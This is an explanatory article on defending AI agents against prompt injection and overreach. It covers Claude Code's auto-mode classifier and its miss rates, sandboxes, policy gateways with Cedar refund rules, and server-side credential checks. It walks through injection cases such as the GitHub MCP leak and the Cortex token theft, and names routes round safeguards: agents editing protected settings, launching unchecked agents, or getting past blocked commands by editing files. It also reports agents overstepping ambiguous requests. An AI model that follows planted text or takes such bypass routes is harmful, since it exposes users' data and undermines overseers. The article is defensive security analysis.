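After blocking three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the client pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. This limits how long a fooled agent can keep trying variations of a blocked action. In an unattended run, where nobody can give approval, the client refuses the action and the agent continues working.

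In newer versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's servers can also compute the classifier's verdict as part of the request that runs the model. If an expected verdict doesn't arrive, the client denies the action. If the server replies that it doesn't review that session, the client goes back to sending its own classifier requests. In every case the client carries out any refusal, so auto mode is still client-side enforcement.

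### How often the classifier is wrong

Published miss rates vary widely, and the highest comes from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Actions that went beyond ambiguous requests | 81% |
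| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, with Apollo Research, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 7% |

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests for server and software maintenance in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. They judged each of the 253 changes that the agent tried to make. Of these changes, 36.8% were edits to files in the project folder, which step 2 allows without running the classifier. When an expected command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

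The test was meant to be hard, and Ji and colleagues don't present their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, which came from different work. The test also predates the changes Anthropic made over the summer and didn't involve planted text. But it did find a weakness that Anthropic had already described. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had identified the danger but then accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history. A set of requests with unclear limits produces many such cases. The file edits are a separate problem, because a better classifier can't block an action that the client never submits to it. Anthropic exempts them because developers can review changes to project files afterwards.

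Anthropic's 17% comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

The 7% comes from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo shared some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic used them to change the classifier. The overall miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%, but that average includes the attacks Anthropic had seen. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of that set, the new version's miss rate would be about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic achieved it mainly by giving the classifier more information about the developer's environment, such as whether a code repository is public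 and whether it has unsaved work. Much of this information is easiest to collect on the developer's machine.

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates across all sessions are probably much lower. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

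Most of these tests concern agents that overstep, and Anthropic tuned the classifier for that problem. A commissioned evaluation of prompt injection by Trajectory Labs recorded no successful attack on Claude models in auto mode. Later that month, according to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. However, the agent in that case ran hostile code without following any planted instruction. In a few runs, the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to stop the harmful program.

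### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, regardless of how the command that started it was worded. The operating system blocks the program from writing outside permitted folders, and its network traffic must go through a proxy that rejects hosts not on a list. Neither check relies on a model to judge whether an action looks suspicious. If planted text leads the developer's agent to run a hostile program inside a sandbox, the program can damage only the files it can write to and send data only to permitted hosts.

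Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, argued that coding agents should run in a sandbox by default. He was unconvinced by defences that rely on AI because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He also noted that auto mode allowed agents to install the packages listed in a project's files. An attacker who compromises one of those packages can get hostile code onto the machine through a routine install command. A classifier would find nothing suspicious in that command, but a sandbox would still restrict what the installed code could do.

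Sandboxes also reduce approval fatigue, because the client can let commands run within the sandbox's limits without the user's approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Somebody has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the machine break the isolation. The developer fixing the refund page might need the package registry, a test database and the company's code host in one afternoon. If the sandbox blocks any of these, the developer may switch it off. Anthropic designed auto mode largely for people who would otherwise run the agent without any checks.

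This is mostly a disagreement about defaults. A developer who configures nothing in Claude Code gets the classifier but has to turn on the sandbox. Anthropic supports using both, and current versions of Claude Code combine them. When a sandboxed command needs the network, the agent names the hosts it needs, the classifier reviews them along with the command, and the client allows access only to those hosts for that one command. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues for deterministic limits on files, network and execution instead of relying solely on prompts or the model's safeguards.

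Willison's argument is stronger where one mistake could be disastrous, because the classifier missed at least one dangerous action in twenty in most of the published tests. Anthropic's is stronger for developers who won't maintain a sandbox. Neither the classifier nor the sandbox does much to protect the refund agent. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. For Claude Code's file, web and MCP tools, Cato Networks, a security vendor whose product distributes Claude Code policies, tells administrators to use permission rules. A refund sent as an MCP call would not pass through the sandbox. Even if it did, the sandbox would have to permit connections to the refund server, and it has no information about who owns an order.

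By November 2026 Willison had moved from restricting the agent's commands towards keeping secrets out of its reach. He was working on what he calls an external sandbox, where the agent runs outside the sandbox and the code it writes runs inside. Willison (2026) describes a proxy that limits which hosts the code can contact and can also insert credentials into its requests, so the code can use a service without holding them.

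### Three ways around a client's rule

A sound client rule can still fail to restrict the agent, most often because the user has loosened it. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run anything. Anthropic did not make clear whether those two percentages are of all users or only of users with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all checks. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, but a developer can leave it by pressing two keys.

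An employer can set rules centrally, and the client gives them priority over the developer's own. But if the retailer writes a soft deny for the classifier, a developer can override it with a personal exception, so Anthropic tells organisations to use ordinary deny rules for anything that must never happen. If a machine has never downloaded the rules and the download fails, a session normally starts without them, unless the administrator or Anthropic has required them. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)* states that such settings "operate as a client-side control", and that on unmanaged devices a user with administrator rights can modify the program itself. Rules in a file that only an administrator can change are stronger, as long as the developer doesn't have administrator rights.

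The agent may also be able to change the rules. It normally runs with the developer's permissions, so the operating system lets it edit any settings file that the developer can edit. Claude Code therefore treats its settings as protected files, and in auto mode the classifier reviews changes to them. The classifier also has rules against the agent typing commands into Claude Code's interface or launching a second agent with its checks turned off. Each rule blocks a particular route, and only if the classifier recognises the attempt. In the mode that skips checks, the agent can write to the protected files without asking. Anthropic also stops the classifier from taking its rules from settings files inside a project, because otherwise anyone who contributed code to the project could add exceptions.

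Finally, a rule in one client doesn't apply to any other client. Suppose the retailer's support application refuses refunds above $500, but the refund server accepts any request with a valid employee credential. An employee's script, a second agent or an attacker's program could use the same credential to request $5,000, and the server would issue the refund. The Cortex attack also relied on reused credentials. Cortex kept login tokens on the user's machine, and PromptArmor showed that the hostile program, once running, could use them to copy and then delete the user's databases on Snowflake's servers. Users could restrict the role the agent used for database queries, but this didn't restrict the attacker's program, because the tokens carried the user's full access.

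## The case for a gateway between the agent and its tools

The retailer can apply one $500 limit to every client by putting it in a gateway between the clients and the tool servers. If the refund server accepts calls only from the gateway, the limit applies to the support application, an employee's script and an attacker's program, and nobody can remove it by editing a file on a laptop.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway of this kind. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that defence in depth requires treating the model as an untrusted actor. Such a model can't be responsible for enforcing its own limits, but an operator who checks its tool calls can leave its planning unrestricted.

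AWS finds problems with several alternatives to a gateway. A fixed workflow removes much of the uncertainty but turns the agent back into a conventional application with a language model as its interface. Human approval reduces the agent's autonomy and leads to approval fatigue. AWS concedes that checks inside the agent's or the tools' code are harder to bypass than a prompt, but a company with many tools ends up with its security rules scattered across all of them. A single checkpoint outside both the agent and the tools gives auditors one set of rules to read.

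That last argument is stronger when there are more tools and teams. The retailer has three tools, and an auditor could find a $500 limit in the refund server's code about as easily as in a gateway. With three hundred tools and a dozen teams, finding the limits in each server's code would be much harder.

### One refund's path through AgentCore

AWS's product has two parts, AgentCore Gateway and Policy. AgentCore Gateway gives an agent a single address for all its remote tools, including older services that the gateway presents as MCP tools. Policy controls which calls the gateway passes on. AWS previewed Policy in December 2025 and announced its general release the following March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

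AWS's *Policy Overview* traces a $450 refund through both parts. The client sends an ordinary MCP call, along with a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed statement of who the caller is. The company's identity provider, the service that logs its staff in, issues the token. From the token and the call, the gateway builds an authorisation request:

| Part of the request | In this example | Where it comes from |
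|---|---|---|
| Principal | User "user-123", with a username and role | The signed token |
| Action | The refund tool | The model's tool call |
| Resource | This gateway | The gateway's own configuration |
| Context | Order 12345, amount 450 | The model's arguments |

The policy engine then evaluates every rule that applies to the request. If the engine allows the call, the gateway forwards it to the refund server. Otherwise, the gateway returns an error without forwarding it. The engine denies anything that no rule permits, so the retailer has to write a rule for each tool the agent needs. The retailer can first run the engine in a log-only mode, which records each decision without blocking anything.

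This is server-side enforcement, though it covers only the calls that actually go through the gateway.

### The refund rule in Cedar

The rules are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation. With shortened names, the retailer's might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"support-gateway"
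)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  principal.hasTag("ticket_customer") &&
  principal.getTag("ticket_customer") == context.input.customerId
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"support-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };
```

The first rule lets support staff issue refunds to the customer whose ticket they are handling. The second blocks any refund above $500, assuming the tool takes whole dollars. A $450 refund matches only the permit rule, so the engine allows it. A $600 refund matches both, and the engine refuses it because in Cedar a matching forbid always overrides a permit, whatever order the rules are in.

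This arrangement is useful when several people write rules. If another team later adds a permit rule that lets managers issue refunds, the $500 limit applies to managers too. If something goes wrong, the retailer can stop all refunds by adding a single forbid rule with no conditions.

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so every evaluation finishes and the same request always gets the same decision from the same rules.

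The "getTag" expressions read claims from the token. AgentCore verifies the token's signature, and the model doesn't have the key to sign a different one. A ticket might convince the model that it is working for the finance director, but the token would still identify a support employee. The "context.input" values are the model's own arguments, so a ticket can influence them. A rule can limit these values but can't establish that they are right, so any refund up to $500 passes, including the $300 one that planted text prompted.

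The model also supplies the customer's identity as an argument, and the permit rule makes it trustworthy by requiring it to match a claim in the token. An employee's token would normally identify only the employee, so the retailer's ticket system would have to arrange for a token naming the customer whenever an employee opens a ticket. The agent must not be able to request a token for a ticket it chooses itself.

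Even then, the rules don't check who owns the order. The model could give the right customer but somebody else's order number. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary rule can use the token's claims and the tool's input but can't refer to other kinds of record, such as the retailer's orders. The refund server still has to look up the order's owner.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

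Because Cedar stores nothing, it would also allow three $400 refunds in a row. In summer 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds conditions on what has already happened in a session. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and AgentCore supports both.

AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example rule that permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. A similar rule might supply the missing check on the order's owner by permitting a refund only if the order lookup tool had already returned that order in the same session, with the same customer as its owner. The gateway would then rely on a record from the retailer's database, which the writer of a ticket can't change.

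Running totals are harder to get right. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a case from AWS's announcement in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The two rules differ by one word, and agents often make calls in parallel.

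A bigger weakness is that the caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. A faulty or compromised client could open a new session for each refund and never reach the cap. AWS acknowledges that such limits apply within a session, not across all of a caller's sessions. If the retailer wants a limit per customer, it needs a lasting record of refunds, and the refund server is the natural place to keep it.

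Dogwood's extra conditions also don't work with AWS's tools for analysing Cedar rules, which are one of Cedar's main attractions. AWS made Dogwood a separate language because of this limitation.

### Checking the rules before they take effect

An operator can write a rule in ordinary English and have AgentCore translate it into Cedar. A language model drafts the translation, and software then checks it twice. The first check compares the draft with a schema generated from the tools' descriptions, which catches references to tools or arguments that don't exist. The second, Cedar Analysis, turns the rule into a mathematical formula and uses automated reasoning to prove properties of it for every possible request, not just a sample as in ordinary testing.

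AWS gives the example of a refund rule that requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum. No customer can meet that condition, so the rule permits nothing, and its author presumably meant "or". Another rule allows a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100, which covers every order. Cedar Analysis finds both errors and returns them for correction. It also checks rules against each other. For example, if one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers, the first has no effect.

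It can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a shop gives a bulk discount on orders of 50 or more items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone then edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so the discount now covers more orders. The old policy would have refused the discount on 73 limited-edition items, and the new one allows it. A reviewer could easily miss this, because the edit adds a condition and so looks like a tightening. Cedar Analysis labels the new policy "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the edit didn't touch.

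These proofs compare rules with other rules, so they can't confirm that a rule does what its author wanted. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* says refunds must be "$500 or less", but its rule allows only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 would be denied. The rule should still pass the checks described above, because it isn't contradictory and doesn't allow everything.

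*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a similar translation system built at the company Sondera. The researchers gave it 88 written rules for an agent that handles medical records. An earlier research team had coded 23 of these by hand, and the system drafted Cedar rules that covered more than those 23. The researchers then applied the Cedar rules to recordings of the agent at work. On ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to change a record, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the set-up.

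That figure is alarming for a policy meant to let useful work continue. Many of the refusals may have been correct, since two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing. The runs were recordings, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would have responded to a refusal by asking for confirmation and then finishing the job. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the written policy their rules covered but did not measure utility. They warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch the protection off.

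### Hiding tools

A gateway can also keep the agent from learning that a tool exists. When the client requests the list of tools, AgentCore Gateway leaves out any that the policy would always deny. It uses partial evaluation, which works out as much of a policy as possible before all the inputs are known. At this stage the engine has the caller's token and each tool's name, but no arguments. If the caller is a trainee whose role permits no refunds, the policy would deny any refund, so the gateway omits the refund tool. The tool stays on the list for a support employee because that decision depends on the amount and the customer.

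Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared this method with a written rule. He built his own MCP proxy and 200 tasks designed to tempt a model into using a forbidden tool. In one, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue an urgent $5,000 refund. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool:

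| Model | No restriction | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool from a list that doesn't include it. The proxy checks permissions again when a call arrives, in case planted text supplies the name of a hidden tool. The other columns probably overstate the danger for current agents, because the models are small or fairly old and the test didn't let them decline to choose a tool.

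When Uppala let the models decline, hiding tools had mixed effects. If no permitted tool could satisfy a request, Qwen made no call 86% of the time, up from 35% with the written rule. But its success on legitimate requests fell from 60.7% to 48.6%, while Llama's rose from 77.9% to 82.1%.

Hiding works best for tools the agent never needs, which rules out the support agent's refund tool.

### Screening what tools return

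Results pass back through the gateway, so it can also stop planted text before the model reads it. AWS added classifiers for this in June 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), they can check the inputs of every call and the outputs of every action the policy has allowed for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information.

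Each classifier scores the text between 0 and 1, and a rule compares the score with a threshold. A forbid rule blocks the call if the score is too high. A "suppressOutput" rule lets the action run and then withholds the result. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, found that such a rule withheld a reply containing an email address and let an ordinary reply through. The retailer could use a suppressOutput rule to keep a suspicious ticket away from the model. The rule would do little for the refund tool's output, because the tool would already have paid the refund.

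The gateway's comparison of the score with the threshold is deterministic, but the score itself can vary. Jinno sent the same violent threat in Japanese four times, and the gateway blocked it three times. Jinno thinks the score was probably fluctuating around the threshold. Four attempts are too few to establish an error rate, and the test used violent language, not prompt injection. But it shows that the gateway can give different verdicts on identical text, which can't happen with the $500 limit.

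The logs have the same weakness. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, describe an open-source policy language that also bases decisions on classifier scores. They point out that if a classifier gives a real attack a score of 0.05, the audit trail will show no error even though the decision is wrong. An auditor can confirm from the log that the gateway applied the rule correctly, but not that the score was right.

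Lowering the threshold catches more malicious tickets, but it also withholds more tickets from genuine customers who write "refund me immediately". Jinno recommends running in log-only mode first to see how scores are distributed. A gateway can avoid judging the wording if it enforces labels that record where text came from.

Screening also disrupts replies that arrive piece by piece, because the gateway needs the whole reply before it can score it. In Jinno's tests, one service's replies arrived all at once after about ten seconds, and two others failed with errors. The delays continued after Jinno deleted the rule.

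An attack that gets past the classifier can still fail. The model may follow a ticket that asks for a $5,000 refund, but the $500 rule will still block it. The classifier matters most for harmful calls that the fixed rules allow.

### Open-source gateways and outside tests

The retailer could also run its own gateway using agentgateway, an open-source project that now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation. Agent Security Index's *MCP gateways & scanners* reports that version 1.7.0, released in October 2026, inspects tool outputs by default and lets operators filter MCP traffic with rules written in an expression language called CEL. Agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* explains how to apply Amazon's classifiers to requests sent to a model and to the model's responses. So the retailer would get much the same combination of fixed rules and fallible screening. It could inspect the code and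 choose where to run it, but it would also have to maintain the gateway.

Cedar doesn't require Amazon's gateway either. *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026) describes a demonstration that adds a check to OpenClaw, which runs just before each tool call. A separate Cedar engine decides whether the call is allowed, but OpenClaw blocks it if it isn't, so this is client-side enforcement.

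A gateway also adds software that can have flaws. The index lists a high-severity flaw in Docker's MCP gateway that let a malicious container image run code on the host machine. Docker fixed it in version 0.42.2. Because a gateway handles calls to many tools, a flaw in it can expose more than a flaw in one tool server would.

Most claims about how well gateways work come from the companies and projects that make them. The index covers 17 gateways and scanners, and in November 2026 it still listed its own laboratory tests as pending for all of them.

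*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the broadest outside test, ran agents through seven gateways, including AgentCore and agentgateway. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the model, indirect attacks succeeded 48.7% of the time through AgentCore and 46.0% through agentgateway. The agents completed 85.3% and 86.7% of ordinary tasks, respectively. The difference in attack success was four attacks out of 150 in a single run, which is too small to show which gateway is safer.

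Three of the other gateways make the agent search for tools instead of giving it the full list. Indirect attacks succeeded 30.9% of the time on average through these, compared with 47.2% through the four that list everything. But almost all of the difference came from attacks hidden in malicious tools, which the agent was less likely to encounter if it had to search. The two designs performed about the same against text planted in the data that tools return. Zheng and colleagues explain that a gateway controls which tools the agent is offered but not what the environment returns.

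That explanation fits the test better than it fits gateways in general, since a gateway that screens outputs has some control over what tools return. Zheng and colleagues ran each product in its default configuration. They probably used a version of agentgateway that didn't yet screen outputs by default, and a default configuration wouldn't include a refund limit or any other rule written for the task. The results are therefore a warning against expecting a gateway to provide protection without a written policy, but they don't show how much a good policy would help. The retailer could measure that by running the same attacks twice, once with its rules in log-only mode and once with the gateway enforcing them.

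## The case for the tool server: credentials, permissions and destination rules

The refund server sends the payment, so a $500 limit in its own code applies whichever route a call takes to reach it. The model, the client or a gateway can also block the call, but an attacker or a careless colleague may find a route that avoids all three. The server can also look up who owns an order before it pays, which the Cedar rules in Amazon's gateway could not do.

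AWS objects that rules end up scattered across many servers. That is a fair objection to putting the $500 limit in the server, since a gateway can enforce it equally well. The objection is weaker for checks that need the server's own records.

Reports from June 2026 show what can happen when a server makes no adequate check of its own. Attackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link a new email address to the accounts. The assistant had the power to take them through account recovery. Willison doubted the story until he saw several sources confirm it. The attackers hadn't planted text anywhere, and he thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection.

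A more suspicious assistant might have refused the request. The service that holds the accounts could also have blocked it, for example by requiring a code sent to the email address already on the account. Meta would have needed another proof of ownership for people who contact support because they have lost that address. In either case, the service could have required proof before changing the account, even if the assistant had already agreed to the change.

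### Who is asking

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show where such a check belongs. In the first version, the model supplied the patient number as an argument to the tool that fetches medical histories. Someone logged in as patient 1 asked for patient 2's history and got it. Quarkslab then added an instruction to the system prompt to access only the logged-in patient's records. The same request now failed, but text planted in a research file still led the assistant to fetch and display patient 2's record.

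The second version takes the patient's identity from the login session, which the application keeps on its own server. The tool can compare the session's patient number with the one the model supplies and refuse if they differ. More simply, it can accept no patient number and return the record of whoever is logged in. With this change, the planted text failed even under the original, weaker system prompt.

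Quarkslab used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might well have ignored the planted text. But the fix works with any model, because planted text can't change an argument the tool doesn't accept.

This is per-user authorisation, in which the server allows or refuses each call according to the rights of the authenticated person the agent is acting for. It suits the medical assistant because each patient may see only one record. The retailer's support employee may refund any customer, so the refund server would also need the signed claim naming the ticket's customer, as the gateway's rule did.

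### One token for public and private repositories

A client that calls another company's tool server usually sends a token with each request, and the token's scope determines what the server will do for whoever presents it. In May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger of a broad scope on GitHub, which hosts public and private code repositories.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing planted text. The account's owner then asked an agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and copied information from them into a proposed change on the public one, where anybody could see it. The information included the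 names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. By default, the client asked the user to approve each call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

The agent was working with the user's account, so it could reach whatever the user could. The attack didn't use a bug in GitHub's server, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) says that developers typically connected their agents with a single personal access token that covered every repository they could open. With a token for the public repository alone, the agent could still have followed the planted text, but GitHub would have refused to return the private files.

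Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem with server-side patches alone. Each request was one the user had every right to make, and nothing in a request to read a private file shows whether its owner wanted that. The firm recommended narrower access and a rule that an agent may work with only one repository per session. It sold a product that enforces such rules outside the server, so it had an interest in this conclusion. GitHub has since added several protections on its side, and they would have had different effects on the 2025 attack:

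| Measure | How it takes effect | Effect on the 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Token limited to the public repository | The user chooses it when creating the token | Stops it, because GitHub refuses to return the private files |
| Scan for passwords and keys in tool calls (August 2025) | On by default for public repositories | Doesn't stop it, because the leaked facts weren't credentials |
| Removal of hidden text from issues and comments (December 2025) | On by default | Doesn't stop it, because the planted text was in plain view |
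| Lockdown mode (December 2025) | The client asks for it | Stops it if the issue's author has no right to change the code |

GitHub (2025) warned when it introduced the scan that scanning wouldn't stop leaks of data other than secrets. Most users can also bypass a block if they mean to publish the secret.

Lockdown mode is the most relevant of the later settings. According to GitHub (2025), it withholds text that people without push access (the right to change the code) have written in public repositories. A request for an outsider's issue returns an error, and a request for a list of comments returns only those from trusted contributors. GitHub's server filters the text, but only if the client adds a header to its requests. A company that wants lockdown for all its developers therefore still has to control their clients or put a gateway between the clients and the server.

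Lockdown also removes text that the user may need. The owner in the demonstration had asked about open issues, and on a public project many of the useful ones come from outsiders. GitHub says developers can turn lockdown off for jobs such as sorting incoming issues, if they have other safety controls. The support agent has a similar job, since customers write all of its tickets.

A server-side check can use the wrong person's credentials. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 of GitHub's MCP server. When several people shared one copy of the server with lockdown on, it checked everyone's requests with the credentials of whoever had connected first, so it could misjudge whether an author was trusted. The entry lists the flaw as medium severity.

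### Why a scope can't follow the task

A user who chooses a token in advance has to guess what the agent will need. If the owner in the GitHub demonstration wanted help with a private project in the morning and public issues in the afternoon, a single token for the day would need access to both.

GitHub's server handles scopes differently depending on the type of token (GitHub, 2026). For older personal tokens, it hides the tools that the token doesn't permit. For newer, fine-grained tokens, it shows every tool, but GitHub rejects any call outside the token's permissions. For clients that log in through OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access, it can request a further scope when a call requires one.

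Asking the user for each permission when it is needed comes closest to matching permissions to the task. But an agent fooled by planted text can trigger the same request, and the decision then depends on a user who may be tired of answering. OAuth credentials also expire quickly, which GitHub (2025) cites as a security advantage. Quick expiry limits the use of a stolen token but doesn't stop prompt injection, because a fooled agent acts while its token is valid.

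A scope also describes a kind of action, so permission to propose changes covers both the change the user requested and the one specified in the planted text. The server cannot distinguish them without more information about the task.

### Dropping to the writer's privileges

That information could identify who wrote the text the agent has read. The agent would then keep only that writer's rights, under a principle that David C credits to Willison and Bista. In David C's example, a company wouldn't give a random outsider access to its privileged tools, so a model processing an outsider's email shouldn't have access to them either.

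In the GitHub demonstration, a stranger could read the public repository and post issues there but couldn't open the owner's private repositories. Under this principle, the agent would have lost access to those once it read the stranger's issue. The owner wouldn't have needed to choose a narrow token beforehand, and the agent could still have summarised the issue.

The principle, applied strictly, forbids the support agent from issuing any refunds, because customers can't issue refunds to themselves. To allow some, the retailer would first have to decide which refunds a customer is entitled to without an employee's judgement. Suppose it allows customers up to $500 back on their own orders if the delivery record shows that the parcel was late. The refund server can then treat the agent's call like a request from a self-service page. It would refuse the $300 refund that planted text had prompted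 if the parcel had arrived on time. Requests outside the rule would go to an employee. The agent would lose much of its freedom to judge unusual complaints, which was the main reason for using a model.

The server also needs reliable information about what the agent has read. The easiest way to provide it is to start a fresh agent for each ticket and have the ticket system issue a token with that customer's rights. An agent that reads messages from two customers should keep only the rights that both have, and after reading messages from a few dozen customers it may have almost none.

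David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. A tool server is a good place to log them. If the refund server refuses five calls in a minute from an agent working on a single ticket, the retailer can suspend that token and read the ticket.

### Certifying what the user asked for

The server could instead receive information about the user's request. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose a short-lived certificate that records what the user has asked for and limits the agent to it. Their system stands on the server side, in front of the application's data, and works as follows:

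1. The system takes the user's authenticated message and leaves out attachments, web pages, tool outputs and the model's earlier replies.
2. A classifier or a set of rules turns the message into a certificate. It lists the permitted kinds of action (such as read, create or delete), the records they may touch and the size of the permitted effect. It also has a confidence score and an expiry time.
3. The system hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover.
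4. When the agent proposes a call, the system estimates its effect and compares the tool, the arguments and the effect with the certificate.
5. It then denies the call, asks the user to clarify, stores the change as a draft, runs a preflight check, asks for confirmation or executes the call.

A draft is a proposed change that waits for a person to approve it. A preflight check works out what a change would affect and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact call. If the user approves the deletion of record 123 and the agent then tries to delete record 124, the hashes differ and the system refuses the call.

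For instance, if a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, an ordinary scope for creating entries would also allow one of 2,350, but the certificate wouldn't. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, the first certificate covers only reading. The system issues a second certificate for the deletion after the user has picked a record.

Zhu and Wang's condition for executing a call has three main parts:

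allowed by the standing permissions **and** valid certificate **and** estimated effect within the certificate

Because all three conditions must hold, a mistaken certificate can never permit a call that the standing permissions forbid, regardless of what the classifier does. Keeping the agent within the user's request does depend on the classifier, since a certificate that is too broad will let through calls the user never asked for. Keeping the agent within the request also requires that the system never underestimate a call's effect.

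The tests confirm that writing the certificate is the hard part. When Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates themselves, the system exposed no unjustified high-risk tool and accepted no mismatched call in 74 attack or ambiguous cases. When three open-weight models wrote the certificates and planned the calls, the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts in 198 attack or ambiguous trials, though it executed no unsafe action. Most of these drafts came from attacks that increased the amount in a new entry, where the certificate's limit was missing or too weak. In a separate test, the models identified the kind of action correctly 73% to 85% of the time, but the exact records only 18% to 58% of the time.

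The absence of unsafe executions is weak evidence that the certificates prevent unsafe actions, because the system also didn't complete any of the legitimate tasks outright in 108 trials. It stored 36 of them as drafts for review, and 67 failed because the model produced a malformed call. The underlying software, which already turned risky changes into drafts, had also executed no unsafe action in the earlier test without certificates. Stronger models would presumably make fewer malformed calls and write tighter certificates, but Zhu and Wang didn't test any.

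Drafts also shift the decision to a reviewer, which is partly why Zhu and Wang count an unsafe draft as a failure. That seems right, given that testers hired by Anthropic approved 86% of plainly dangerous commands. When Zhu and Wang rescored the same runs with a stricter reading of amounts and limits, unsafe drafts fell from 20% of attack trials to none, but useful drafts also fell, from 33% of legitimate trials to 14%.

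An employee who tells the support agent to "deal with this ticket" hasn't named an order or an amount, so a certificate based only on that message can't limit either. Those details are in the ticket, which the system rightly treats as untrusted. If the employee reads the ticket and asks for "a refund of up to $300 on order 5512", the certificate can limit both, but the employee has then done most of the agent's work.

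### Restricting where data can go

Other server-side rules limit where the agent can send data without restricting what it reads or how it reasons. They help against exfiltration because an attacker gains nothing from private data they never receive. Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In a review of OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which is unrelated to GitHub's setting, he argued that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest of the three to remove without making the agent much less useful (Willison, 2026).

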